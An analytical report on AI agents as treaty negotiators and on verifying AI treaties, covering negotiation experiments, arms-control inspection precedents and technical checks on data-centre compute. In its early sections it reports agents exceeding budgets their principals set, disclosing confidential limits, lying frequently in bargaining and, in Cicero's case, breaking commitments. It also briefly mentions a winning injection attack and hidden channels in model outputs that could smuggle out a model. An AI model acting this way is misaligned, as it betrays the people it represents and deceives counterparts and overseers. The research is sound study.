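Agents sometimes break the limits their principals set. In the bargains over consumer goods, Zhu and colleagues gave buyer agents five budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in just under 3%. All the breaches happened with budgets below the retail price. Some agents also kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a firm minimum.

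Generous budgets caused a different failure. Although the prompt told buyers to get the lowest price and avoid revealing their budget, many disclosed it when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Buyers with the largest budgets won discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest, because buyers tended to accept any price they could afford. An agent negotiating for a government has to know the most that the government would concede. If it behaves like these buyers, it will accept a deal at that limit instead of seeking a better one.

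Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. In the PieArena tests, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. Most models almost never accepted a deal worse than walking away. Models varied more in how well they followed instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 returned its final terms in the required format only 68% of the time, often because it added comments to an otherwise correct answer.

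Lying has not declined in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro lied about 40% of the time and GPT-5.2 34%, compared with 11% for Grok 4. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. When price was the only issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate rose from 23% to 50%. The researchers suggest that price haggling relies on claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer or an urgent need to sell. Nobody can check a developer's claim to have a secret lead either.

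An official who reviews the final draft would catch some of these failures, such as a term that breaks a limit or an arithmetic error. But the review comes too late if the delegate has already disclosed the limit, and the official may have no way of knowing that it did. False statements by the delegate could also damage relations between governments, even if officials never authorised them.

A Microsoft test also cast doubt on one premise of automated negotiation, that software can compare far more options than people can. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants' agents or hired contractors. When agents received the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, raising the number of results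 from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A mediator built entirely from a language model might likewise favour the first acceptable package it finds. It would be safer to have the language model find out what the parties want and then pass their scores to ordinary optimisation software, which can compare many options without being affected by their order.

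### Mediators

Experiments on mediation are scarcer. The best known is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants on social and political questions. Each member of a group wrote an opinion, and the system drafted a statement it predicted the whole group would endorse. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. The researchers had trained the system on earlier participants' ratings to maximise group approval.

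In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, about 56% to 44%, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, while groups that only shared their opinions were not. This suggests that the mediation had an effect beyond that of hearing what others thought.

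The Habermas Machine experiment was a mild test of facilitation, because participants did not have to give anything up to endorse a statement and could gain little by lying about their opinions. The system has not been tested with parties who could gain by misreporting their priorities, as the two developers in the previous section could.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test whether AI mediation tools work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. That objection has some force in diplomacy, where officials who have negotiated together for months often have to handle the disputes that follow.

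*AI and the Future of Mediation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a supporting role for AI in peace talks. It could help small mediation teams translate, explore scenarios and monitor a signed agreement. The paper also warns that the same tools could undermine a mediator's neutrality, confidentiality or control of the process.

### Diplomacy and peace talks

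Meta's Cicero, from 2022, remains a useful precedent because its test continued after players reached agreements, while most newer tests end when the parties agree. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time, with nothing to make them keep their promises. Over 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Meta had tried to make it honest, but it did well partly by betraying people. Peter Park and other researchers later identified games in which it made commitments and then broke them.

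The Futures Lab at CSIS has applied language models to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Its *Strategic Headwinds* offers a simulator for a peace agreement, with 20 issues grouped under territory, security, the economy and justice. Users draft a deal, and the simulator assesses whether it would last. The aim is to keep every main party above a minimum level of satisfaction, much as a mediator looks for a package of terms. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that the researchers trained the underlying model on hundreds of peace treaties, along with news articles.

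CSIS inferred the parties' preferences from published plans and proposals, but governments bargaining over a war have good reason to publish positions that differ from what they would accept. CSIS also compared the model's answers with surveys of experts. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* reports that both the model's answers and the surveys indicated that avoiding legal recognition of Russian-occupied territory would be critical for Ukraine. This match is weak evidence that the model is right, since the experts know the same history that the model learned from.

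Another Futures Lab study, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that all eight models it tested recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 also generally recommended more escalation than models such as Claude and GPT. These versions are now old, and the bias may have changed. But if it persists in any form, giving two governments the same model would not guarantee them equal delegates. Jensen, a researcher on the project, told Michigan Public that it is "really difficult to know" why a model reaches a given result.

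### Would the results hold for a treaty?

Most of these bargains had low stakes, known rules and someone to make sure the deal went through. A treaty between rivals in AI would have none of these advantages, and the lack of an enforcer matters most. In the software tests, a deal was final once both agents accepted it. In Project Deal, colleagues swapped goods at an event run by their employer. Only Cicero's games let a party agree to a deal and then break it, so the other experiments can't show whether better negotiators would produce agreements that rivals keep.

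The rules were also simpler. Each PieArena agent was told what every outcome was worth to it, and the researchers acknowledge that real people struggle to state their preferences this way, especially when they must weigh money against safety. Project Deal was more realistic because it interviewed people, but one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. A government's views on a pause in AI development would be much harder to elicit, and a mistake would have more serious consequences.

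People would also try harder to cheat if the stakes were higher. One competition entrant wrote a successful injection attack to win a prize, and an intelligence service would have far more time, money and skill. We can therefore probably learn more about treaty talks from the failures in these experiments than from the successes. The successes do support using AI delegates to explore possible packages before talks begin, with officials checking each one. Governments could test this without handing over any authority by having delegates replay old negotiations whose records are now public.

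None of these experiments produced an agreement between governments or between AI laboratories. Published accounts of the US–China steps in 2026 describe talks between leaders and senior officials. The uses outside experiments are commercial. MIT Sloan says that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. In November 2023, CNBC reported that software from the British company Luminance had negotiated a non-disclosure agreement with a copy of itself, and that people were needed only to sign it. Courts can enforce such contracts if either company breaks them.

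## What it takes to verify a treaty

No court could make two governments keep a promise to slow down AI development, so each would want its own evidence that the other was complying. Verification is meant to supply that evidence. It overlaps with monitoring, which means collecting observations such as satellite photographs. Governments do this with or without a treaty. Verification also draws on transparency, a party's openness about its own activities. Suppose a treaty caps the number of chips at a site. The owner publishes its purchases (transparency), and a camera at the loading dock records deliveries (monitoring). Verification means comparing both records with the cap. If the owner has too many chips, verification succeeds once the other side knows, even if no enforcement follows.

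### Correct, complete and in time

Verifiers usually start from a declaration and check whether it is correct. For example, if a party declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions, they check whether it did. They also have to check whether the declaration is complete, because an accurate account of nine data centres is of little use if there is an undeclared tenth. And they have to detect a breach early enough for the other side to respond.

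*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem for AI in a similar way. For declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of AI chips running for several months), verifiers have to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, they have to account for everything that known data centres do and show that there are no hidden ones.

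The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear programmes are not used to make weapons, also separates these tasks. In most countries it looks for diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. It also sets target times for detecting diversion, such as one month for a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is roughly enough for one bomb (IAEA, 2025).

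AI may allow verifiers less time to detect a violation. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that verifiers provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a prohibited training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. Take the payoff table for developers A and B, and suppose A cheats on a deal to slow down. If B finds out in time to start racing too, A gets 1, and if B doesn't, A gets 4. When p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth on average

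4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the deal has a payoff of 3. Compared with that, a party that cheats gains 1 if it escapes detection and loses 2 if it is caught, so cheating has no expected advantage once the probability of detection, p, reaches one third.

The probability of detection, p, needed to deter cheating rises quickly with the payoff from racing alone. If racing alone is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9p, and p has to reach 7/9, or about 78%. A government that expects the winner of the race to take everything would value racing alone even more, so verification would have to be nearly perfect.

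The chance of detection also depends on how long the cheating lasts. If B has an independent 5% chance of noticing each month, A has a 46% chance of being caught over a year but only a 14% chance over a three-month training run. Verifiers therefore have to assess p over the shortest breach that would matter.

The calculation also covers only A's incentives. B gets 0 whenever A's cheating goes unnoticed, so B may want a chance of detection well above one in three before it signs. The calculation assumes that B will act on what it finds and that A estimates p correctly. A leader who is overconfident about keeping secrets might cheat even when the true chance of detection is high.

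### Samples and false alarms

Inspectors can't visit every site, but they can have a good chance of finding a breach by visiting a random sample. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, 10 of them are in breach, and inspectors choose 100 at random. They have a 90% chance of missing any particular site, but only about a 35% chance of missing all ten in breach (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Their chance of finding at least one breach is therefore about 65%, nearly twice the one-third chance needed according to the payoff table. About 40 visits would be enough to reach one third.

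A party that cheats is less likely to be caught if it concentrates the breach at fewer sites. If only one site is in breach, 100 visits have a 10% chance of finding it, and inspectors would need 334 visits to raise that chance to one third. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, the chance that 100 visits catch at least one of ten breaches falls from 65% to about 40%. Inspectors who choose only from the declared list cannot find undeclared sites.

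False accusations can be as damaging as missed breaches. If an automated check wrongly flags 1% of honest workloads, it will produce about 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest workloads. If there are also 10 real breaches and the check catches 9 of them, only 9 of the 109 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Running a second, independent check with the same error rate on the flagged workloads would leave about one false accusation, but two checks are rarely fully independent, since unusual but legitimate software might trigger both. It would therefore be safer to treat a flag as grounds for a question or a visit than as proof of a breach.

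False alarms also reduce the payoff from keeping the deal. Suppose there is a chance f that a false accusation ends the deal and both developers start racing. Keeping the deal is then worth 3 − 2f, and p, the chance of catching a cheater, must be at least (1 + 2f)/3 to deter cheating. If f is 10%, this threshold rises from 33% to 40%. A more sensitive alarm strengthens deterrence only if it raises p by more than two thirds of the increase in f.

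### How nuclear inspectors work

Under IAEA safeguards, states report how much nuclear material they hold, and inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

It is harder to verify that a state has declared all its nuclear material than to verify that what it declared is accurate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines its own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence services, then investigates suspect sites. It does this much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access. Even with that access, the work is slow. According to a European Union statement published by its diplomatic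 service, the EEAS, the agency had reached its "broader conclusion", which covers both declared and undeclared material, for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, relied more on counting. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes its procedures in detail. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year, the two sides exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and they notified each other of changes between exchanges. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier.

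Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts showed them its front section under a cover, and the inspectors counted the bumps and compared the total with the declared number of warheads. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry, which was inaccurate but easy to check. A limit on AI compute could use a similar convention, for instance by assuming that every chip always runs at full speed.

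According to Morić and Korda, inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of cheating. Even when inspections came at short notice, the host had an hour after the announcement before it had to lock down the base, and Russia often used that hour to move mobile launchers out.

### When inspectors have no access

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a very large biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001. Daley blames the collapse partly on disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley also blames the technology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory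 around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its record in Syria shows why it matters whether a state's declaration is complete. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material when it joined in 2013, and international inspectors oversaw its destruction. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspection body held the Syrian government responsible. Verifying that Syria had destroyed what it declared did not guarantee that it had declared everything.

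Even an established verification system can lose track of the material it monitors. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency then withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Of Iran's 22 declared facilities, only those at the Bushehr power plant had recently been accessible to inspectors. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

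### The price of being inspected

States don't always want inspections, even when inspections could make an agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring good enough to reassure one side may expose too much about the other. In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival watches it. The first state can allow monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also show the rival how to attack its bases or recruit people for a coup.

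Monitoring must make detection likely enough that neither side gains by arming in secret, but it must not reveal so much that a rival would do better to break the deal and use its advantage. In some cases no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

The payoff table can show a rough version of this trade-off. Suppose A and B inspect each other, and a developer that breaks the deal can also exploit what it learned as an inspector. More thorough inspections detect more cheating but also reveal more, so let this knowledge be worth g × p. Cheating is now worth 4 − 3p + gp, and p has to reach 1/(3 − g) to deter it. If g is 0, the threshold is one third, as before. If g is 1, it is one half, and if g is 2, detection has to be certain. If g is above 2, no inspections are good enough, because the knowledge they reveal makes cheating worthwhile even when detection is certain.

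Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three sets of cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had little left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, but the powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

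Espionage may not explain every failure, though. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. That claim seems too strong for 1963, when both governments had accepted some inspections in principle, although they also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

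Daley expects AI to make the trade-off worse. Routine records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is, and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. Governments would fear this and share less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and give opponents of the deal a reason to demand more access.

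His remedy is "filterability", a design that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

### What AI already does for inspectors

Much of an inspector's work is watching recordings. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, expect the growing volume of footage to keep straining its resources. Software can already take over part of this work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a tool for Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the European Union. The tool picks out periods when something relevant may have happened, and can reduce the number of events needing close human review over six months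 from 700 to 11, according to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

That is the developer's own figure. The centre also claims that the tool still detects everything that matters, but gives no error rate. For verification, the error rate matters more than the hours saved, because if one of the 689 discarded events showed a diversion, the inspectors would probably never look at it.

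The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarizes a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI already helps to review footage and sort public information, but cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. One reason is that governments would be unlikely to accept an accusation that no official was prepared to defend.

Satellites could automate more of the verification. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, Morić and Korda proposed replacing on-site visits with "cooperative technical means", under which each side helps the other to observe it from orbit. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch air bases while an algorithm detected, classified and counted the bombers. Sharper optical satellites would then read codes painted on the aircraft. On request, the country being inspected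 would open silo doors or uncover a missile's front section as a satellite passed.

These methods could give an upper limit on the number of warheads, but they couldn't distinguish a warhead from a decoy. They would also need frequent images. By one estimate, crews take about 12 hours to load a large Russian missile into its silo, so they could finish between one daily imaging pass and the next.

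Morić and Korda find some encouragement in a January 2025 US assessment. Nearly two years after Russia suspended the treaty, US officials expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But they also had secret intelligence and knowledge from years of inspections, which a new agreement on AI would lack.

Satellites are best at detecting large construction projects. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. A silo needs a hole many metres deep, and the digging is hard to hide. A forbidden training run in an existing data centre would be harder to detect this way because it requires no construction.

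### Chips are easier to count than their uses

AI chips have some of the features that make missiles and uranium countable. They are physical objects, only a few factories can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need a lot of power and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits one job among several sites, to let many small data centres work as one large one.

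The nuclear analogy is much weaker for software. Diverting a kilogram of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but nothing is missing after someone copies a trained model. A developer would also find it very hard to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, whereas a country that exceeds a missile limit can cut up the extra missiles while inspectors watch.

Chips, like reactors, can serve civil or military purposes, which also complicates verification. Inspectors can measure the material a reactor produces, but a chip normally keeps no lasting trace of last month's work, so counting chips on a single visit reveals little about how they have been used. In this respect, a data centre is more like a fermenter than a missile silo. Verifiers would need continuous records that the operator cannot alter.

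A fixed compute limit can also come to allow more capable models over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer under the same cap could train a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer during inference, without a new training run. The parties would therefore have to revise the limits regularly, and they could dispute each revision.

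Scher and Thiergart still think that verifying many agreements on AI is probably feasible, even at short notice. Most of the techniques they examine need years of development, but they believe physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. An early agreement would then depend on the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse, especially where the same chips are also used for military work.

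## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Suppose developer A has promised that one of its data centres, with 10,000 AI chips, will only serve approved models to customers. A visitor would see the same racks, cables and fans whether the chips were answering questions or training a new model, so developer B needs evidence of what the chips computed. The most detailed proposals would have A keep records that it cannot rewrite later. B would then check a random sample by recomputation, which means rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware to see whether the results match.

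### From a declaration to a verdict

The party being checked first declares which approved model each group of chips is running, when, and with what software and settings. It identifies each model by a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters. A hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.

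Equipment on the site's cables then records the traffic going in and out. It computes a hash of each batch and sends the hash to B straight away, while A keeps the traffic. B can't read customers' messages from the hashes, but A can't later alter its records without detection, because an altered record wouldn't match the hash B already holds.

Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. A must then send the prompts and answers behind them to a sealed computing facility that both sides trust, so that B's inspectors never see them. The facility checks that the records match the hashes, runs the approved model on the same prompts, and compares its results with the recorded answers.

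Checking a random sample of the records takes little computation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 random ones has a 96% chance of catching at least one, however many records there are. At their assumed rate of about 2,000 tokens per second per chip, A's site would produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If each record covers 100 tokens, the sample contains 320,000 tokens, which a single chip could regenerate in under three minutes.

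A mismatch does not prove a violation, because it could come from a software fault, an error in the declaration or a harmless numerical difference. The facility could repeat the run on the same type of chip that A used, and B could then ask for logs or send inspectors. If A can't produce the data behind a hash, that is more suspicious than a result that differs slightly.

Even if every sampled record passes, some chips may have done other work that left no record. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, in which they add up the computation that the verified work required and compare it with what the site could have done. Over 100 days, A's 10,000 chips could realistically perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If verified work accounts for 90% of that, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP are still unexplained. The comparison is difficult because a chip that is generating text often has spare arithmetic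 capacity, so it could do other work even when its records show it was busy the whole time.

### Recording traffic without a shared processor

A would worry that a recording device built by B might copy A's secrets, and B would worry that a device built by A might hash something other than the real traffic. They could look for a processor that both trust, but Cankaya and his co-authors cite a survey which found that no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture.

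Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes the content of the traffic in both directions, including prompts, answers and any data that the site downloads. It leaves the addressing information on each packet unhashed, but overwrites the parts that a sender could choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the addressing information nor the timing can carry a hidden message.

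Each side relies only on its own processors and watches the other's through passive optical splitters. A splitter is a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, so both sides receive the same signal and neither can change the other's copy. B's processor computes the hashes. A sees everything it sends to B, computes the same hashes itself, and confirms that nothing else is leaving. A's equipment controls when the hashes go out, to prevent B's processor from signalling through their timing, and B uses another splitter to check that A hasn't altered them.

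The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the packet labels, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. A and B therefore each commit to a number, reveal it, and combine the two. As long as at least one party chose at random, the other can't control the result.

Each hash also has to cover enough text to keep that text secret. If a hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, B could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in the same wrapper and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

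Their cost estimates are for a much larger site than A's, with 100,000 chips that send out 200 million tokens, or about 40 gigabytes, per second. Hashing that much data would take up less than a seventh of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. They assume very wasteful storage, with every token in its own packet. B would then store 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and A would store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic. A's disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping tokens together could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

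The researchers have not built the device, and their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for that site. The device's components are more mature. Engineers have built equipment that cleans up packet labels at more than 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses similar network taps to timestamp trades. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

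The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself or limit what information comes in. It would also be useless if the site had another way to communicate, so it depends on close physical monitoring. The largest remaining gap is that information could be hidden in the models' own answers. In the worst case, answers from 200,000 chips could carry about 40 megabits of hidden information per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. This gap exists because a re-run in the sealed facility won't necessarily give exactly the same numbers.

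### Why a re-run gives different numbers

Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, the result rounds back to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does billions of these calculations for each token. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many customers' requests the server is handling.

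Most of these differences have no visible effect. Occasionally, though, two candidate tokens have almost the same score, and a rounding difference determines which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt with random sampling turned off.

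*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes three ways to handle machines getting slightly different results from the same computation. Software can force every machine to do the operations in the same order, so the results match to the last bit. Developers can replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to check but changes the model slightly. Or the verifier can accept small differences.

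Fixing the order would suit a treaty best, since any mismatch would then mean that something had changed. It has usually slowed computation, and it works best when both sides run the same hardware and software. The slowdown may be shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software of this kind with its V4 model in 2026, apparently with little loss of performance.

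Karvonen and colleagues instead set a tolerance. A model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. To vary its answers, the server adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a "temperature" setting T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random values. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise, and its totals should differ from the provider's only by rounding. For each token, the verifier calculates a gap, which is its total for the token it would have picked minus its total for the token the provider reported. More than 98% of the time these are the same token and the gap is zero. When an honest provider reports a different token because two totals are nearly tied, the totals might be 7.31 and 7.30, a gap of 0.01. A provider running an altered model will more often report tokens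 with large gaps. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

To decide how large an average to accept, the verifier runs the approved model on every set-up it is willing to allow, such as different chips or different ways of dividing the model among them. It sets the threshold near the top of the range of averages from these runs. Checking an answer is typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the verifier can process the whole answer at once instead of writing it token by token.

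In laboratory tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, this method almost perfectly detected a model whose parameters had been compressed to 4-bit numbers, from at most 300 tokens of output. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the model's working memory was compressed, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A different model would presumably be easier to detect than either. A related method compares compact summaries of the model's internal calculations. It needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression, but it can't check how the provider chose the tokens.

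This tolerance makes the test less sensitive. When the researchers accepted two types of Nvidia chip as honest, their basic test could no longer detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, in the 30-billion-parameter model, though it could when both sides used the same chip and software. One popular software package differed from the others about as much as the working-memory compression did, so the researchers left it out of their main tests. They say it is up to the user which differences count as noise. In a treaty, A and B would have to negotiate this, and A would have an interest in counting more differences as noise.

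Most of the reported results allow a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, inspectors who judged 3,200 honest records one at a time would wrongly fail about 32. They would do better to pool the evidence across many records and then re-run the doubtful ones on matching hardware. *TAO* (2025) proposes another way to settle disputes, which sets an acceptable range for each mathematical operation inside the model. If the two sides disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute step by step to a single operation that takes little computation to check.

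In principle, A could avoid recomputation by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically, without revealing the data, that A did the calculation correctly. This is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to commit to and another 18 days to prove.

Recomputation could also verify training. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's parameters as they train it, so that a verifier can pick a stretch between two snapshots and repeat it with the declared data. That could show, for example, that an approved model came from the training run that A declared. But each training step starts from the result of the last one, so rounding differences can build up. Repeating a stretch also takes as much computing as the original,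 and re-running 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would occupy 10,000 chips for about three days. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to mislead a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

### What a power meter can rule out

Recomputation tests the work that A has recorded. A power meter could help detect work that A hasn't recorded, since every calculation uses energy and a meter outside the chips doesn't depend on A's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing such a meter could miss, using measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip.

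The energy a calculation uses varies, mainly with the number format and to a lesser extent with the data. Suppose the declared work could have used anything from 50 to 100 units of energy, and the meter reads 100. An inspector can't tell from the meter alone whether the declared work used all 100 units or used 50 and left 50 for something else.

The researchers found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared number format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run some formats faster than others. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. A meter alone is therefore weak evidence of whether A is keeping its promise.

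The hidden share is much smaller if the verifier can also re-run the declared work and measure how much compute it actually uses. Under the strictest conditions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the share falls to 5.9%. If that percentage held for A's 10,000 chips, it would leave room for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work over 100 days. At a site with 200,000 chips, it would leave room for about 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a 2023 US executive order temporarily required developers to report their training runs. The acceptable percentage may therefore need to be lower for larger sites.

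These results combine laboratory measurements with theory. The researchers read energy use from a counter on the chip, which they could trust because they controlled the chip, and they assumed that the declared work ran.

### Reading workloads from an H200's supply current

A meter that adds up energy discards the moment-to-moment pattern of the current, and that pattern can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 belonging to a test facility run by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. A Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the current through a cable, surrounded the chip's auxiliary power supply, and an oscilloscope sampled the coil's signal about 200,000 times a second.

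Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. Every AI workload used a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. Other runs trained the model openly, trained it in five disguised ways, or did work unrelated to AI.

Earlier researchers mostly trained classifiers on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that two such classifiers from 2026 identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but one's detection rate fell as low as 43% on a disguise it had not been trained on. Kimpson's detector was trained only on declared work and flagged anything that looked different. It divided the recordings into five-second windows and summarised each with 25 measurements of the shape of the current. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, and the detector raised an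 alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded it.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under all five disguises. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the median delay before the alarm was 3 seconds.

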